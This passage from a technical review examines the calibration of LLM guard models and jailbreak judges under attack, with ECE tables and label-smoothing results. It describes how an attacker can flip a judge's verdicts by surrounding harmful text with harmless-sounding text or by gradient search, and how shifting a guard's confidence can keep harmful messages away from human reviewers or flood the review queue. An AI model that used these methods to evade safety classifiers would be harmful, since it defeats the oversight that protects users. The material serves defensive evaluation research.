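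Label smoothing makes a wrong score less extreme but doesn't correct it. A classifier that fits labels smoothed by 0.1 would give a disguised harmful request a score of at least 0.05, but a request that fooled it would still get through at the usual threshold.

### Jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested guard models on 602 conversations from HarmBench in which automated attacks had disguised the harmful requests. The table compares the models' ECE, in percent, on these jailbreak prompts and on HarmBench's plain harmful prompts. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison is rough.

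| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak, temperature | Jailbreak, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 |
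| Average | 37.2 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The paper gives averages of 54.0% for the original scores, 52.1% with temperature scaling and 43.3% with contextual calibration. The first two leave out WildGuard, and the third doesn't match the individual results whether or not WildGuard is included. The averages in the table include all six models.

Calibration worsened most for the guards that were best calibrated on plain prompts. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 37 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and by 29 for WildGuard. The first Llama Guard and the Aegis models were already poorly calibrated on plain prompts, and their ECE changed much less.

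Long prompts don't explain the miscalibration. When Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak prompts by length, all three Llama Guard models had a high ECE in every group. Llama Guard 3's ECE was highest on the shortest prompts (49.6%) and lowest on the longest (33.4%).

The paper doesn't say how the jailbreak prompts are labelled, but the results suggest that all of them count as harmful. On such a set, anything that raises harm scores lowers ECE. Contextual calibration raised the scores of every guard except the defensive Aegis model, the only guard whose ECE got worse. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the guards became better at recognising attacks.

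If every prompt is harmful, WildGuard's reported F1 score of 92.8% is hard to reconcile with its ECE of 34.9%. With no harmless prompts there can be no false positives, so this F1 score means that WildGuard correctly classified about 87% of the prompts as harmful. The 13% it missed can account for at most 13 points of the ECE. The rest would have to come from correct classifications with an average confidence of 0.75 or less, which would be unusually low for this model.

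The temperature scaling results give another reason for doubt. The same temperature raised WildGuard's ECE on both datasets of plain harmful prompts, as expected if it made mostly correct verdicts less confident. On the jailbreak prompts, it lowered ECE slightly. That fits better if WildGuard confidently missed about a third of those prompts, but then its F1 score would be only about 79%. One of the two published figures may be wrong, or they may come from different sets of prompts.

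### Is it easier to judge the response?

The guards were much better calibrated when they judged the chatbot's responses to the jailbreak prompts. The average ECE of nine guards was 20.3%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 18.1% (the paper gives 17.1%), and contextual calibration raised it to 24.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that calibration was better on responses because attacks make the prompts more unusual than the responses.

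Harm should be harder to hide in a response than in a prompt, because the attacker controls every word of the prompt but influences the response only through the chatbot. The response also has to contain the harmful information in a form the attacker can use. Attackers can still partly get around this by asking for an answer in code.

But the difference in ECE exaggerates the advantage, because only about 45% of the responses were harmful. A guard that labeled everything safe with full confidence would have an ECE of 100% on the prompts but about 45% on the responses.

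A fairer test keeps the responses the same and changes the prompts shown with them. When Liu and colleagues paired almost the same set of responses with the plain versions of the requests, the nine guards had an average ECE of 19.8%, so disguising the prompt made little difference on average. But the effect varied by model. Disguising the prompt raised ECE from 15.1% to 27.1% for HarmBench-Llama and lowered it from 27.2% to 20.8% for Llama Guard 3. Some guards rely heavily on the prompt when judging a response, so an operator could test whether showing them the response alone works better.

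### Judges that measure whether attacks succeed

Researchers also use classifiers to judge whether a jailbreak worked. The attack success rate is the share of responses classified as harmful, so the classifier's errors distort the reported results for attacks and defences.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 HarmBench responses. Three people had labelled each response, and 270 were harmful by majority vote. Gao uses "calibration" to mean agreement with these labels and doesn't report ECE. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

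| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Attack success rate it would report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama, a trained classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |
| Human majority | – | – | 45 |

The same responses would therefore give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. The three general models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well do better. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of attacks that hide requests in symbols or images, checked GPT-5-mini against human labels. The model wrongly flagged 5% and missed 23%, and its agreement with the human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

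Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For HarmBench-Llama, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. The correction doesn't account for harm the judge misses, though, so it makes the estimate worse for the other three judges.

The correction can also fail for HarmBench-Llama when the success rate changes. Suppose a new defence lowers the true rate to 5%, while the judge still catches 97% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. The measured success rate would be 20%, and correcting it with the old precision would lower it only to 17%. A researcher would need a new sample of human labels after adding the defence.

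An attacker can also fool the judge without removing the harm. Gao left the harmful text unchanged and surrounded it with four kinds of harmless-sounding text. For the three general models, at least one kind reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct "harmful" verdicts, although the 100% figure comes from only 16 responses. For HarmBench-Llama, the figure was 3.4%.

HarmBench-Llama was much weaker against an attacker with access to its weights. An automated search that used the model's gradients reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts, so high confidence on the original text gave little protection. Two people checked 80 responses from Gao's successful attacks and, after resolving five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

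### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its verdict. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested this on image classifiers. One version of the method needs only the classifier's output. It tries small changes to an image and keeps each one that moves the confidence in the desired direction without changing the verdict.

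The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | ECE (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 91.6 |
| Lower the confidence | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Raise the confidence | 12.4 | 99.6 |
| Give each image a random confidence | 55.8 | 51.4 |
| Lower it for right verdicts, raise it for wrong ones | 60.6 | 50.2 |

Raising confidence did less damage to ECE because most verdicts were right and already confident. The attack in the last row is the most harmful in theory. With *K* classes and accuracy *q*, it can bring ECE up to

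$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

The first term comes from wrong verdicts with a confidence of 1, and the second from right verdicts with the lowest possible confidence. For a guard model with two verdicts and 90% accuracy, the limit is 55%.

The attacker needs to know which verdicts are right. This is difficult for an outsider attacking an image classifier, but people who send harmful messages usually know they are harmful. If the guard already calls such a message safe, raising the guard's confidence keeps the message away from human reviewers. An attacker could also fill the review queue by sending many harmless messages altered to lower the guard's confidence. An operator who monitored only the verdicts would not notice either attack.

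Temperature scaling gave almost no protection. It lowered the ResNet's ECE to 3.4% on ordinary images, but ECE was 64.3% after the strongest attack. A single temperature can't restore the original confidences because the attack changes each image's confidence by a different amount.

Obadinma and colleagues had more success with a method that moves all low confidences into a higher, narrower range. It lowered ECE after the attack to 21.8%. But giving every verdict a confidence of 88.1% would reduce ECE to zero, so a lower ECE doesn't show that the confidences once again distinguish doubtful verdicts from reliable ones.

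The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROCs of 90% to 100% for the ordinary attack, but only 54% to 90% for the version that lowers confidence. These experiments all used images, where an attacker can make tiny changes to every pixel. Changes to text are coarser, so the figures may not apply to guard models.

### Did label smoothing make classifiers robust?

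Some early research suggested that label smoothing could protect classifiers from attack. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing makes an image classifier's logits less sensitive to changes in the image. To a first approximation, an attack must change the image by at least

$$\frac{\text{logit gap}}{\text{rate at which the gap changes}}$$

to reverse the verdict. Lowering the rate at which the gap changes makes an attack harder, provided that the gap stays the same. But smoothing also narrows the gap. If it divides both by ten, the attacker needs exactly the same change as before.

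In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading the early results could be. They compared a smoothed network with two that had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The standard attack follows the network's gradients from one starting point, while the three stronger ones search more widely.

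| Training | No attack | Standard attack | Stronger attack 1 | Stronger attack 2 | Stronger attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 94.7 | 74.8 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Adversarial training, standard | 86.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 84.9 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 53.2 |

Label smoothing looked far better than adversarial training under the standard attack but gave almost no protection against a second, stronger attack. Smoothing had mostly made the network's gradients unreliable for finding inputs where it would fail. Attacks built against an ordinary network also worked on the smoothed one.

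Fu and colleagues used smoothing of 0.9, which sets a target of 0.19 for the right class and 0.09 for each of the other nine. Milder smoothing may behave differently. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites evidence that moderate smoothing can improve robustness during adversarial training. But its own experiment shows that smoothing can hide gradients in adversarial training too, so a developer still needs to test against several kinds of attack.

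The results for text are somewhat more encouraging. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with and without label smoothing of 0.45. It then attacked both versions by replacing words in the reviews with similar ones. The table shows percentages without and with smoothing.

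| Attack | Uses gradients | Attacks that succeeded | Average confidence in the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 96.4 → 88.9 | 78.4 → 63.6 |
| BAE | No | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.9 → 68.4 |
| SemAttack | Yes | 86.4 → 54.1 | 80.1 → 64.6 |

Smoothing helped most against the attack that uses gradients, but the same pattern would appear if smoothing hid the gradients from the attack. It lowered the success rates of the other two attacks by only a few percentage points. The classifier became less confident in its wrong verdicts, but strong smoothing also lowers its confidence in correct ones, so these figures don't show whether a reviewer would find the attacked texts more easily.

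### Overconfidence can look like robustness

Extreme overconfidence can hide a classifier's weakness to attacks too. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked a DeBERTa classifier of film reviews with four methods, under which its accuracy was 18% to 31%. They then divided its logits by a very small temperature, which pushed every confidence close to 100%. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to between 38% and 66%.

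The change couldn't have made the classifier more robust, because it left every verdict the same. It only made the attacks less effective at finding weaknesses. The attacks search for word changes that lower the classifier's confidence, which are hard to detect when the score is fixed near 100%. When the attackers rescaled the scores with their own temperature, accuracy fell back to between 18% and 31%.

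An overconfident guard model could therefore seem safer in testing than a calibrated one. Calibrating a guard may also make its published scores more useful to an attacker. An operator can reduce that risk by showing users only the verdict, but this doesn't help if the guard's weights are public, since an attacker can then read and rescale the logits directly.

Raina and colleagues found a smaller but real improvement when they used a high temperature during training. They divided the logits by 200 inside the loss, so the classifier needs a gap of about 590 between the two classes' logits to reach 95% confidence, and training pushes them much further apart. Accuracy against the four attacks rose by 3 to 14 percentage points, even after the attackers rescaled the scores, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point. Label smoothing instead limits the gap between the raw logits, so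 improving calibration and improving robustness may require different training.

### Soft labels for adversarial examples

Adversarial training normally gives an attacked example the same hard label as the original. Yu, Li and colleagues (*Soften to Defend*, 2024) argue that this encourages an image classifier to memorise labels that no longer fit the altered images. Their method mixes the hard label with a running average of the classifier's own predictions. Accuracy under attack reached 56.4%, and the gap between training and test images shrank to as little as 0.4 percentage points. They found fixed smoothing less reliable because it treats all wrong classes as equally likely.

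Another approach is to soften the label more when the attack changes the image more. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, mix the original label with an even split over the classes. The original label's share is

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)\right)^{\rho},$$

where *d* is the size of the change, $d_{\max}$ is the largest change used in training, and ρ controls how quickly the label softens. With ρ = 10 and two classes, a change one-tenth of the maximum size gives the right class a target of 0.67. At half the maximum, the target is almost exactly 0.5.

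The classifier learns to be unsure about altered images, so the system can reject any image that gets a low confidence score. Stutz and colleagues report that this improved robustness to types of attack not used in training. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the ordinary images that the classifier got right, and tested the system with attacks designed to produce high confidence.

Despite the method's name, its confidence may still be badly calibrated. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that training controls the probability of the true class, while the system has to use the probability of the class the network chose. These probabilities differ whenever the network chooses the wrong class.

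Two other studies use attacks or altered data to decide how much to soften each label. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that models tend to be poorly calibrated on images that are easy to attack. Softening those images' labels more than others improved calibration, especially on shifted data. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) softens the labels of altered training images according to how far each image is from its original, and reports better accuracy, calibration and robustness.

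These methods don't transfer easily to guard models. A heavily altered image may be harder to recognise, but a disguised request for a weapon is as harmful as a plain one. Training on a target of 0.5 for disguised requests would push the guard to predict that half of them are harmless. Such a target could still be useful if the operator sends every uncertain case to a reviewer, but at an ordinary threshold it would let more attacks through.

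A soft label makes more sense when harmless users write the same way attackers do. If 30% of prompts with a certain fictional framing are harmful and the guard can't distinguish them from the rest, 0.3 is the right score. If it can, hard labels on both kinds would teach it more. Training for stable scores across paraphrases, as Pinneri and Louizos did, is closer to what a guard needs. However, their paraphrases came from a language model that wasn't searching for the wording with the lowest harm score.
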